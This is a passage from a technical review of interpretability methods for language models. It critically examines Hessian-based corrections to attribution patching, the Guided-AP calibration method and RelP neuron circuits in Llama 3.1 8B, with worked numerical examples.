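An attention head's output is a list of numbers, and a layer contains many neurons, so the general correction needs second derivatives for pairs of numbers. The Hessian, H, is the table of these second derivatives. Its entry for i and j is the rate at which the slope for i changes as j changes. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, H has about 206 million entries. The quadratic term in the correction, ½ δᵀHδ, requires only the product Hδ, a list as long as δ, so the individual entries of H aren't needed.

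Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute such a product exactly, without building the table, in about the time a gradient takes. He worked with a network's weights, and noted that other researchers had already used second derivatives to estimate the effect of deleting a weight. Zhang and Wang's version for activations has three steps:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep the record of that computation.
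2. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of δ and add up the results, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number, treating δ as constant. The result is Hδ.

Suppose the metric is a²b, and a goes from 1 to 2 while b goes from 3 to 5. The gradient is (2ab, a²), which is (6, 1) at the start, and δ is (1, 2), so the first-order estimate of the change is 6 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 8. The single number in step 2 is 2ab × 1 + a² × 2. Its derivatives are 2b + 4a with respect to a and 2a with respect to b, so Hδ is (10, 2) at the start. The quadratic term is ½ × (1 × 10 + 2 × 2) = 7. Adding it gives a corrected estimate of 15, which is much closer to the true change of 17.

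This estimate is for moving a and b together. If a and b are two neurons and we want the effect of each alone, the joint product gives the wrong correction. The estimates would be 6 + ½ × 10 = 11 for a and 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 for b, but the exact effects are 9 and 2. The excess comes from the interaction between the two neurons. A separate product with only a moving gives a second derivative of 6 and an estimate of 6 + ½ × 6 = 9, which is exact. Correcting the estimates of single effects therefore takes one product per neuron.

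Zhang and Wang define each component's correction using that component's own second derivatives, but their implementation notes describe reading all the corrections from a single joint product. These are different quantities, and most of the method's claimed speed advantage depends on the joint version.

The time needed to compute one product varies with the software. In a benchmark from ICLR Blogposts, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library, but four to five times as long for two transformer models in PyTorch, which was less optimised for this at the time. Zhang and Wang report that their correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching.

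### The neuron's own curvature

The central finding of *When Attribution Patching Lies* is that the error comes from the network downstream of a component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. For MLP neurons in three models, Zhang and Wang found that the metric's second derivative with respect to the neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the neuron's nonlinear function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction that used the neuron's own second derivative had an error of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

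For neurons, this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If z is the neuron's input and h = f(z) its output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = d²M/dh² × f′(z)² + dM/dh × f″(z)

The first term is the downstream curvature. The second is the neuron's own curvature, multiplied by the metric's response to the neuron's output. Comparing the total with f″(z) leaves out that multiplier. If the metric were linear in h with a slope of 10, all the curvature would be the neuron's own, yet the total would be ten times f″(z). Because the multiplier differs from neuron to neuron, the correlation between the total and f″(z) could be close to zero even if all the curvature were the neurons' own.

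Zhang and Wang's own measurements before and after the nonlinearity provide a better test. The table gives median relative errors for MLP neurons.

| Model | Where they took the estimate | Attribution patching | With one-step correction | Median reduction per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Before the nonlinearity | 35.2% | 11.7% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-410M | After | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
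| Pythia-2.8B | Before | 35.4% | 15.6% | 55.8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | After | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| GPT-2 small | Before | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The exact effect and the downstream network are the same whether the estimate is taken before or after the neuron's nonlinearity. The error is about six to eight times smaller after the nonlinearity, so most of the error before it must come from the nonlinearity itself. Another of Zhang and Wang's tests supports this. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, where only a normalisation and a linear map separate the neurons from the logits, the error before the nonlinearity was still 33.3% for a raw logit.

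In Pythia-2.8B, estimating a neuron's effect at its output, after the nonlinearity, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives an error of 6.2% without second derivatives. Estimating it at the input and correcting the estimate with second derivatives gives 15.6%. Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching at the output because the correction adds little there. They also compared their method with AtP* on neurons and found errors of 11.7% for their method and 33.8% for AtP*, but they took the estimates before the nonlinearity, which left out one of the choices that make AtP* work.

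The finding does hold for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which comes after its softmax, so any remaining error must arise downstream of the head.

### Screen, flag and fix

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction relative to the estimate it would correct:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

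A high R means the estimate is unreliable. In the a³ example, R is 3/3 = 1, while the true error is 4/3 of the estimate. The two differ only because R leaves out the remainder.

The score can be more useful than the correction, as with a saturated attention weight. In the earlier example, the weight falls by 0.878, but the first-order estimate of the fall is only 0.02. One second-order step raises the estimate to about 0.10, which is still nearly nine times too small. But the score R is about 4, which correctly marks the estimate as untrustworthy.

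The proposed procedure screens all components with attribution patching, flags those with a score above a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones. In a test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50% and missed about 60. It flagged about 1,440 estimates (40%), but only 36% of these had errors that large, so some 920 were false alarms. The area under the detection curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The score was much better at detecting errors among components that matter. The area rose above 0.97 in every model when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation, or the quarter with the smallest effects.

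They report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2, with a threshold of 0.1, captured 97% of the full correction's gain with 28% of its computation. This saving is doubtful because the numerator of R is the correction itself, so the 28% cannot include computing the scores. Once a score is known, applying the correction takes one addition. The procedure could save computation for a fix that needs more of it, such as a five-step correction or an exact measurement, but the reported figure is for the one-step version.

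The gain also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the procedure flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and the median error fell by only 10%, 24% and 30% respectively. Correcting every component reduced the median error for attention heads in these models by 72% to 90%.

### The five largest effects

The main evaluation covers attention heads in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang measure each head's effect on the log probability of the correct token. For each prompt, they take the five heads with the largest exact effects, average the absolute errors of the estimates for those heads, and divide by the range of exact effects. The three tasks are naming the person who receives an object, completing a fact, and completing a date range with a later year. In the last two, the contrasting prompt replaces one original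 token with a random one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.41% | 0.62% | not run | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| GPT-2 small, recipient | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
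| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |

With five steps, the error for Llama falls by 82% on the recipient task but by only 8% on facts, where the estimates for the most important heads remain off by about half the range of effects. With one step, the error for Pythia-410M on the recipient task more than doubles. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a change in activation that is too large for a single Taylor step, as in the a/(1 + a) example.

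According to the paper's text, one step reduces the top-five error for attention heads by 72 to 90%, but its main results do not support this. Across the 14 combinations of model and task, the median reduction is about 26%, and only Gemma-2-2B on the later-year task exceeds 72%. That case is questionable because the paper did not run the other methods on it, on the grounds that Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens. The range of 72 to 90% comes from a different table, which reports the median reduction in error over all heads, not the top five. Typical heads had errors of only 4 to 7% before the correction. The quoted range for neurons before the nonlinearity, 56 to 67%, also refers to typical components.

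Better estimates sometimes improve the ranking of the components with the largest effects. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names has an effect of 0.765 on the recipient task, the seventh largest of any head. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and it increases the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%. On the later-year task, five steps raised the overlap with GPT-2's true top five from 70.1% to 83.2%.

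The correction hardly changes the ranking as a whole. On GPT-2's recipient task, the rank correlation with the exact effects was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. In Pythia-410M, one correction step lowered a standard measure of the quality of the top five from 1.00 to 0.70. Someone who wants only a list of candidates to verify therefore gains less from the correction than the fall in error suggests.

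### The comparison with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, also estimates that head's exact effect. Ten steps of integrated gradients take ten backward passes, the same number as five second-order steps. With ten passes each, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the methods on seven of nine tasks. The second-order method had lower errors on the other two, 2.97% against 3.30% and 2.94% against 3.16%.

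They also report that their method beat integrated gradients with 3.5 times less computation. On Pythia-410M's recipient task, their method had an error of 18.03% with five steps, while integrated gradients had 18.47% with 35. But with ten steps, which take as much computation as five of theirs, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26%, slightly but not significantly lower than their method's.

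It is odd that extra steps did not help. With only one head moving, both methods should approach the exact effect as the steps become finer. Zhang and Wang say the recovery on this task follows the predicted 1/K² rate, but at that rate an error of 47.48% would fall to about 1.9% after five steps. The metric may change so abruptly that the steps miss it, or some mismatch between the estimated and measured effects may remain. It is similarly unclear why ten-step integrated gradients barely changes the large errors on facts.

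Where first derivatives are taken also matters. In the a³ example, a single gradient at the midpoint, a = 1.5, gives 6.75, which is as accurate as two second-order steps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that midpoint gradients came close to the measured effect of patching a model's whole hidden state. It also shows that, on mirrored sets of prompts, starting-point gradients have about twice the error of midpoint gradients, with the opposite sign. The a³ example has the same ratio, since the slopes at its two ends, 3 and 12, average 7.5, which is too high by 0.5, while the midpoint estimate is too low by 0.25.

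The claimed advantage over integrated gradients is greatest in large models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps of integrated gradients per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task, while their one-step correction ran in 2.4 to 28.7 hours. But they also report five-step results for Llama, and by their own count five second-order steps take ten backward passes per head too. Computing one joint second-derivative product for all heads would avoid the separate passes, but it would bring in the interactions that the correction is supposed to exclude. Integrated gradients can also move all heads together, which takes only ten passes per prompt.

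### When measuring is quicker than correcting

Correcting one neuron's estimate separately takes a forward pass and two backward passes, or about five forward passes if a backward pass counts as two. Measuring the neuron's exact effect takes one forward pass, so correcting neurons individually is both slower and less accurate than measuring them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues confirmed this in October 2026. They applied the corrections to 256 highly ranked neurons per layer in the Gemma-2-9B experiment used to test GradDrop, with the same measure of error.

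| Method | Error: recipient | Error: facts | Error: agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% | 0.3 |
| One second-order step | 1.321% | 1.758% | 1.029% | 19 |
| Five second-order steps | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.928% | 169–170 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.313% | 1.757% | 0.924% | 73–74 |
| Exact effects of about 256 neurons | 1.292% | 1.725% | 0.909% | 1.3–2.6 |
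| Exact effects of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

Five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring every neuron in the layer. Integrated gradients was as accurate in less than half the time. Measuring about the same number of neurons exactly was better than either and took under three seconds. Exact measurement was faster partly because a graphics card can run many patched forward passes in one batch. In a separate test on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements.

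Second derivatives would still be worthwhile if one product could correct thousands of neurons. The interactions can be removed from a joint product by giving each neuron's δ a random sign, computing the product, multiplying each entry by that neuron's signed δ, and averaging over many random draws. A neuron's own curvature always enters with the same sign, while the interactions change sign and cancel on average. For a in the a²b example, the result is 6 + 4 = 10 when the signs match and 6 − 4 = 2 when they differ, which averages to the correct 6.

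The difficulty is that this method needs many draws. Pearlmutter suggested in 1993 that a Hessian's diagonal, which holds each weight's own curvature, would become less dominant as networks grew. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for attention heads in Qwen3-8B. As they increased the number of heads from 32 to 1,152, the median ratio of a head's combined interactions to its own curvature rose from 5.8 to 77.2. The noise falls with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to the size of the typical head's own curvature would take about 6,000 products, whereas measuring all 1,152 heads exactly takes 1,152 forward passes.

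## Correcting the estimates with a few exact measurements

After about 256 exact measurements per layer, the estimates for more than 14,000 neurons in each Gemma-2-9B layer still had their original errors. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, uses part of the same measurement budget to learn the errors attribution patching makes on a given prompt or task. It then corrects the estimates for unmeasured neurons.

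### Patterns in the errors

If the errors were independent noise, measuring one neuron would reveal nothing about the next. Guided-AP relies on evidence that they are not.

On subject-verb agreement, a few components account for a large share of the error. Measuring the roughly 2% of Gemma's neurons with the largest estimates removed about a third of it. The error is much less concentrated in a few components for the tasks of naming the recipient and completing facts.

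Errors on a single prompt also tend to share a sign. Depending on the task, at least three quarters of a layer's neurons had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations. If each neuron's sign were a coin flip, this would practically never happen in a layer of 14,336 neurons.

Finally, a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues split a set of prompts in half and compared the errors of the same attention heads in the two halves. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 across two models and three tasks. These results are for heads and may not carry over fully to neurons. Errors from cancelling effects, which Kramár and colleagues found to depend on the prompt, should recur less.

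### The algorithm for one prompt

With a budget of 256 measurements for a layer, the single-prompt version works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching, and sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, ignoring its sign.
2. Cut the sorted list into eight equal strata and measure eight random neurons from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
3. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its exact effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
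4. Use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot, as in ordinary verification.
5. Give every measured neuron its exact effect, and add the median error to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.

Suppose a layer has six neurons, A to F, and the budget is four exact measurements. The pilot measures one neuron drawn from each of three strata of two, in this case B, D and E. The fourth measurement goes to A, which has the largest estimate of the remaining neurons.

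| Neuron | Estimate | Exact effect | Error | Treatment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.40 | Measured, largest estimate | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | Measured, pilot | 0.60 |
| C | −0.30 | −0.23 | +0.07 | Shifted | −0.25 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 | Measured, pilot | 0.26 |
| E | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | Measured, pilot | −0.05 |
| F | 0.02 | 0.06 | +0.04 | Shifted | 0.07 |

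The pilot errors are −0.30, +0.06 and +0.05, so the median is +0.05. Adding it to the estimates for C and F leaves errors of 0.02 and 0.01, or 0.03 in total. Ordinary verification would use the four measurements on A, B, C and D and leave the estimates for E and F unchanged, with a total error of 0.09.

Using the median matters here because B's error is so different from the others. Correcting by the mean of the three pilot errors, −0.06, would move the estimates for C and F in the wrong direction and raise the total error to 0.24. On real models, the median beat the mean in all nine combinations of model and task. On Gemma's recipient task, the median lowered the error by 17.3% relative to verification alone, compared with 5.0% for the mean.

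A pilot of 64 is enough even for a very large layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the median of n pilot errors falls outside the band from the (½ − t) to the (½ + t) quantile of all the layer's errors with probability at most

2 × exp(−2nt²)

For n = 64 and a probability of 5%, t is about 0.17, so the pilot median lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles at least 95% of the time. This bound does not depend on the number of neurons. If three quarters of the errors share a sign, every error in that band has that sign, so the shift goes in the right direction. With 16 measurements, the band widens to roughly the 16th to the 84th percentile, which is too wide to guarantee the direction. In the experiments, pilots of 32 or 64 measurements did slightly better than pilots of 16, and increasing the number to 128 gave no consistent further improvement.

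The pilot spends most of its measurements on neurons with small estimates, which ordinary verification would have skipped. On Gemma, the resulting loss was small. On facts, it was 0.36 percentage points, compared with a net gain of 26.2 points. Used as a common shift, the pilot's median also achieved 96% to 97% of what the best possible common shift would have.

### Why the pilot must be representative

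Skipping the pilot and using the median error of the verified neurons can make the other estimates worse, though it saves computation because the verified neurons' exact effects are already known. In the six-neuron example, the verified neurons would be A, B, C and D, with a median error of −0.12. Subtracting 0.12 from the estimates for E and F, which are already too low, raises the total error from 0.09 to 0.33.

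Zhang and colleagues ran this control with the same 256 measurements. It did worse than verification without any shift in eight of nine settings. On Gemma, the error was 1.93 times as large on the recipient task and 1.80 times as large on agreement. On agreement in Qwen3-32B, it nearly quadrupled, judging from their figures. The exception was facts on Gemma, where the control lowered the error by 3%, compared with 26% for Guided-AP. The errors for neurons with large estimates evidently differ from those for other neurons, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

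Statisticians know this problem from surveys and human labelling. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) corrects a large set of cheap predictions by the errors found on a small labelled sample. In its simplest form, the estimate of an average is

average of the predictions + average of (true value − prediction) over the labelled sample

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating AI systems with fewer human ratings, and notes that the result is unbiased even if the predictions are biased. This holds only if the labelled examples come from the same population as the rest. Asiaee (2026) describes a similar problem for experiments on networks in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. When a researcher steers the interventions towards suspected failures, a plain average describes the wrong population.

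Weighting can correct this in some cases. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) collects more labels where the predictions are uncertain, then weights each label according to its probability of selection. This works only if every item had some chance of being selected. Verification from the top gives most neurons no chance, so no weights could make its errors representative. Guided-AP needs no weights because it samples equally from strata of equal size, so each of Gemma's 14,336 neurons has the same 1 in 224 chance of entering the pilot. The stratification itself adds almost nothing, since a simple random sample of 64 neurons gave the same improvement on Gemma to within a tenth of a percentage point.

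### Accuracy and running time

The main test compares Guided-AP with ordinary verification given the same running time. The table shows the reduction in mean absolute error, followed by Guided-AP's remaining error as a share of the total exact effects. The last column shows the time verification needs to reduce that share to 1%.

| Model and task | Reduction in mean error | Guided-AP: remaining error | Guided-AP: seconds per layer | Verification to 1%: seconds per layer |
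|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, recipient | 17.4% | 0.94% | 2.08 | 16.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 26.2% | 1.20% | 1.30 | 21.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B, agreement | 19.9% | 0.71% | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-14B, recipient | 24.0% | 1.34% | 2.95 | 73.12 |
| Qwen3-14B, facts | 12.3% | 0.57% | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, agreement | 10.9% | 0.58% | 1.64 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, recipient | 17.3% | 1.09% | 6.52 | 126.55 |
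| Qwen3-32B, facts | 17.5% | 1.09% | 3.54 | 67.22 |
| Qwen3-32B, agreement | 13.7% | 0.66% | 3.55 | 1.16 |

The gain was consistent on Gemma, where Guided-AP had the lower error on 96 to 98 of the 100 prompt groups for each task. On Qwen3-32B, measuring 256 of a layer's 25,600 neurons (1%) reduced the error by 14% to 18%. In the Gemma comparison, Guided-AP also had a lower error than the Hessian-based corrections and integrated gradients, and it took a small fraction of their time.

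Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy a researcher wants. Zhang and colleagues fixed three targets in advance, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, which gave 27 combinations of target, model and task. Guided-AP reached the target faster in only one of them, the recipient task on Gemma at 1%, where it was 7.9 times as fast. On the agreement task in Gemma, 32 verification measurements reached 1% in about a third of Guided-AP's running time. On the facts task in Qwen3-14B, plain attribution patching was already below 1%. At 2%, plain attribution patching or 16 measurements always sufficed. With 256 measurements, Guided-AP never reached 0.5%.

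On Qwen3-32B, verification took 5.9 to 14.7 times as long as Guided-AP to reach the same error. This comparison is more favourable to Guided-AP because the target is whatever error Guided-AP reached. Zhang and colleagues also chose the comparison after seeing the results.

Rounding could also produce a shared error. Each exact effect is a difference from the same clean run, so a rounding error in that run shifts every measured effect by the same amount, and a common shift would correct it too. To check this, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the last step, from hidden state to logits, in double precision. Measured against these values, the original scores' advantage fell from 17.4% to 10.1% on Gemma's recipient task, from 17.5% to 8.2% on facts in Qwen3-32B, and from 10.9% to 4.1% on agreement in Qwen3-14B. When the pilot measurements also used double precision, the advantage rose to 16.3%,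 14.2% and 9.5%, recovering most of the loss. Rounding in the last step therefore doesn't explain the shared error, though the rest of the network still ran in single precision.

### Learning from earlier prompts

The single-prompt version starts over with each prompt. If the estimates' errors recur across prompts, a researcher who studies thousands of prompts from one task could instead measure some components exactly on a few prompts and apply what they learn to the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B (1,152 heads) and Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads). For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts and evaluated the result on 100 other prompts. They measured the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, so the measurements covered only 10% to 28% of the heads.

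One use of these measurements is to correct a head's average effect over the whole task:

corrected average = average estimate + average error on the calibration prompts where the head was measured

Heads without measurements keep their estimates. On facts, the correction lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the evaluation prompts. Using the 1,600 measurements directly as averages, without the estimates, gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as the correction. The estimates track much of how a head's effect varies between prompts, so a few measurements give more accurate averages when they are used only to correct the estimates' error.

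On the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, the same problem that the pilot avoids in the single-prompt version. Suppose a head has an error of −0.40 on the 5 calibration prompts where its estimate is large, and no error on the other 45, so its average error is −0.04. Measuring it only on those 5 prompts would give a correction of −0.40 and leave an error of 0.36, nine times the size of the original. A correction helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true error. On agreement, Zhang and colleagues could not establish a benefit in either model.

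The other use is to decide which heads to verify on later prompts. Guided-AP predicts the size of each head's error, ignoring its sign, from the head's current estimate and past errors, then measures the heads with the largest predicted errors. A head whose error is +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the rest has an average error of 0, so its average needs no correction, but the head is still worth measuring on every prompt.

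The results for this use are mixed. With 16 measurements per prompt and the calibration spread over 10,000 prompts, the learned choice lowered the error on the recipient task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with verification using the same total compute. On facts, it raised the error by 20% and 18% in the two models, because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors and there was little left to learn.

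Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant called ProbeCal, which calibrates with second derivatives instead of exact measurements. Random-sign Hessian-vector products are too noisy on a single prompt, so ProbeCal pools them over the 50 calibration prompts. With 128 measurements per later prompt, ProbeCal lowered the error on facts by 31% and 35%, while Guided-AP's own calibration made almost no difference there. Second derivatives may therefore be more useful for deciding what to measure than for replacing the measurement.

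### When calibration repays its cost

Calibration is a fixed cost that a researcher recovers a little at a time, on each later prompt. The break-even point is

number of prompts = cost of calibration / saving per prompt

If calibration takes 600 seconds and then saves 0.3 seconds per prompt, for example, it takes 2,000 prompts to make up that time. The measured set-up times, including loading the model, were between 384 and 1,050 seconds.

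| Use of the calibration | Prompts needed to break even, where it helps |
|---|---|
| Correcting average effects | 527 to 2,744 |
| Choosing what to verify, 16 measurements per prompt | 1,900 to 24,000 |
| Choosing what to verify, 128 measurements per prompt | 900 to 15,500 |

The ranges for choosing what to verify cover both kinds of calibration. All the figures are projected from measured compute and the errors on 100 evaluation prompts, since nobody ran an analysis of 24,000 prompts.

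With 100 prompts, ordinary verification was better than learning in every setting. With 1,000 prompts, 108 of 120 comparisons on choosing what to verify favoured ordinary verification with statistical significance, and none favoured learning. *When Attribution Patching Lies* used between 35 and 280 prompts per task. Studies this small would not benefit from learning across prompts, but they could still use the single-prompt version.

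### Why the top ten hardly change

Guided-AP's lower error rarely changes which neurons a researcher would pick out. On single prompts, both ordinary verification and Guided-AP found nearly all of the top ten neurons in each layer, because both measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. Guided-AP also adds the same number to all the other estimates, which mostly preserves their order by absolute value. The order of two neurons can change only if their estimates have opposite signs or the shift changes the sign of one. In the six-neuron example, Guided-AP's total error is two thirds lower than verification's, but A and B rank first under both methods.

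Recall of the top ten heads can get worse while the mean error improves. In one setting on the recipient task in Qwen3-8B, ProbeCal lowered the mean error by 11%, but the share of the top ten heads it found fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. With 16 measurements per prompt, recall fell by 3 to 7 percentage points in some settings on that task.

The correction is more useful when scores are added together, because errors with the same sign accumulate. If 14,000 neurons each have an error of +0.0001, no individual score is noticeably wrong, but the sum of the scores is off by 1.4.

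## Small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Guided-AP improves the scores of a given list of candidates, but a researcher who wants a small circuit may gain more by changing the list. Arora and colleagues scored a different set of numbers in the same MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, and their circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

The question was whether circuits of plain neurons could be as small as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE expands a layer's activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero on any one input, and learns to rebuild the activations from the few that are active. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The part of the activations that the features fail to reproduce is called the error term. The SAEs for Llama have eight times as many features as the layer has activations.

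### Which numbers to score

Earlier comparisons tested SAE features against MLP outputs. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden activations, which a matrix compresses into 4,096 outputs. Suppose one hidden neuron distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones. A circuit built from activations can include just that neuron, but the neuron contributes to nearly all of the 4,096 outputs, so a circuit built from outputs needs most of them to carry the same signal. Scoring activations means searching 3.5 times as many candidates, but the sets of neurons that work well are far smaller.

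Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function is responsible. It acts on each hidden activation separately, which makes training more likely to align useful quantities with individual neurons, while no such function acts on individual outputs. Consistent with this explanation, the activations' scores were more extreme and came from throughout the network, whereas the highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two layers. A circuit built from the top-ranked candidates needs fewer of them when a few have very large scores.

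With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of activations were only somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A different scoring method eliminated this difference.

### How RelP works

RelP, short for relevance patching, computes gradients in a simplified copy of the network. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as another group, whose name for it they adopted. The forward pass is the ordinary one, so every activation has its real value. The backward pass differs in four places:

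1. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size. RelP treats that size as a constant.
2. Llama's nonlinear function, SiLU, is z × σ(z), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. RelP keeps the value of σ(z) from the forward pass and treats it as a constant.
3. RelP also holds the attention weights constant, so each head adds up information from other tokens in fixed proportions.
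4. Each MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. RelP halves the gradient that flows back through this product, which is called the half rule.

The score of a neuron is then

score = (activation − baseline) × gradient of the metric in the simplified network

One backward pass gives this gradient for every neuron, and each score takes one further multiplication.

Conservation follows from the four rules. The first three make everything except the products linear, and in a linear function the inputs times their gradients add up to the output. In a product a × b, they add up to twice the output, because each input times its gradient is ab. The half rule removes this doubling, so the total credit stays equal to the metric as it passes back through each layer. This total includes credit that bypasses the MLP along the residual stream, so the credits of one MLP's neurons add up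 only to that MLP's share.

### A score through one gated unit

Suppose an early neuron v has an activation of 2 and feeds a later neuron, which computes a gate g = v and a second number u = 1.5v. The metric is half the later neuron's activation:

metric = 0.5 × g × σ(g) × u

Here g is 2, u is 3 and σ(2) is 0.88, so the metric is 2.64. With σ held at 0.88, the gradient for v is 0.5 × 0.88 × 3 = 1.32 through g and 0.5 × 0.88 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.32 through u. The half rule reduces each to 0.66, for a total of 1.32. With a baseline of zero, the score of v is 2 × 1.32 = 2.64, which equals the drop in the metric when v is set to 0.

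| Method | Baseline v = 0 | Baseline v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in the metric | 2.64 | 2.09 |
| RelP | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| RelP without the half rule | 5.28 | 2.64 |
| Attribution patching | 5.91 | 2.96 |

The proof covers only a baseline of zero. In the second column, where the contrasting prompt gives v a value of 1, RelP's estimate is 37% too low, about as far off as attribution patching's, which is 41% too high.

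Freezing σ replaces a function's slope with its output divided by its input, as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does when the reference values are zero. This also handles saturation. In the metric min(1, h1 + h2), with both neurons at 1, the function's input is 2 and its output is 1, so the frozen ratio is 1/2 and each neuron scores 1/2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same answer but require more passes.

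Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its score for a neuron omits any effect the neuron has by changing which tokens a later head attends to, however large that effect is. AtP*, by contrast, recomputes these weights when it scores queries and keys.

### Subject-verb agreement

The main test uses four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars". Each example is paired with a contrasting sentence whose subject differs in number. For each kind, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs, kept the k highest-scoring ones, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. They repeated this for many values of k. All the tests ran on the original network, so a bad approximation in the backward pass can only lead to a worse circuit.

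RelP reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. Llama has 458,752 MLP neurons per token, so this is less than 0.05% of that number. Integrated gradients needed larger circuits, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used only one. RelP also does well on a public benchmark of larger components.

The two measures together are much stronger evidence than either alone, because a circuit can be highly faithful even if a backup exists outside it. Here, removing the 200 neurons eliminates nearly all of the preference for the right verb, so the other neurons contain no large backup. The top 200 may not be the smallest set that works, because the ranking doesn't account for how neurons combine. Only MLP neurons are candidates, so the attention layers keep running throughout, and the circuit doesn't show how information about the subject's number reaches the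 verb.

With RelP, circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of SAE features. The comparison favors the SAEs in one respect, because a circuit could include an error term as a single item, even though that term contains everything the features missed. However, the Llama test covers only one family of SAEs. RelP slightly improved the circuits built from SAE features of MLP outputs, but not those built from features of the residual stream.

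Neurons in the circuit often have a recognisable connection to grammar. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". They found mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to grammatical number at the subject and the preposition after it, including one that is active on plural nouns in several languages. Late-layer neurons at the last noun favour one verb form over the other. The automatic descriptions can obscure the connection to grammar. For example, one mentions the token "podem", which seems irrelevant to readers who don't know that it is a plural verb meaning "they can" in Portuguese.

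### Without contrasting sentences, and with connections

Many behaviours have no obvious contrasting prompt, so Arora and colleagues repeated the test with only the original sentences for scoring and a baseline of zero. Activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results held whether the evaluation replaced neurons with their averages or with zero. But the evaluation still measured the difference between the two verb forms, so this version does not cover behaviours where the relevant alternative answer is unknown.

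They also scored connections between neurons. The effect of a source neuron on a target neuron is the source's activation times the gradient of the target's activation with respect to the source's activation. Dividing this effect by the target's activation and multiplying by the target's own score gives the connection's score, which is the share of the metric attributed to that connection. If the target has an activation of 4 and a score of 2, and the source contributes 1 of the 4, the connection's score is 0.5.

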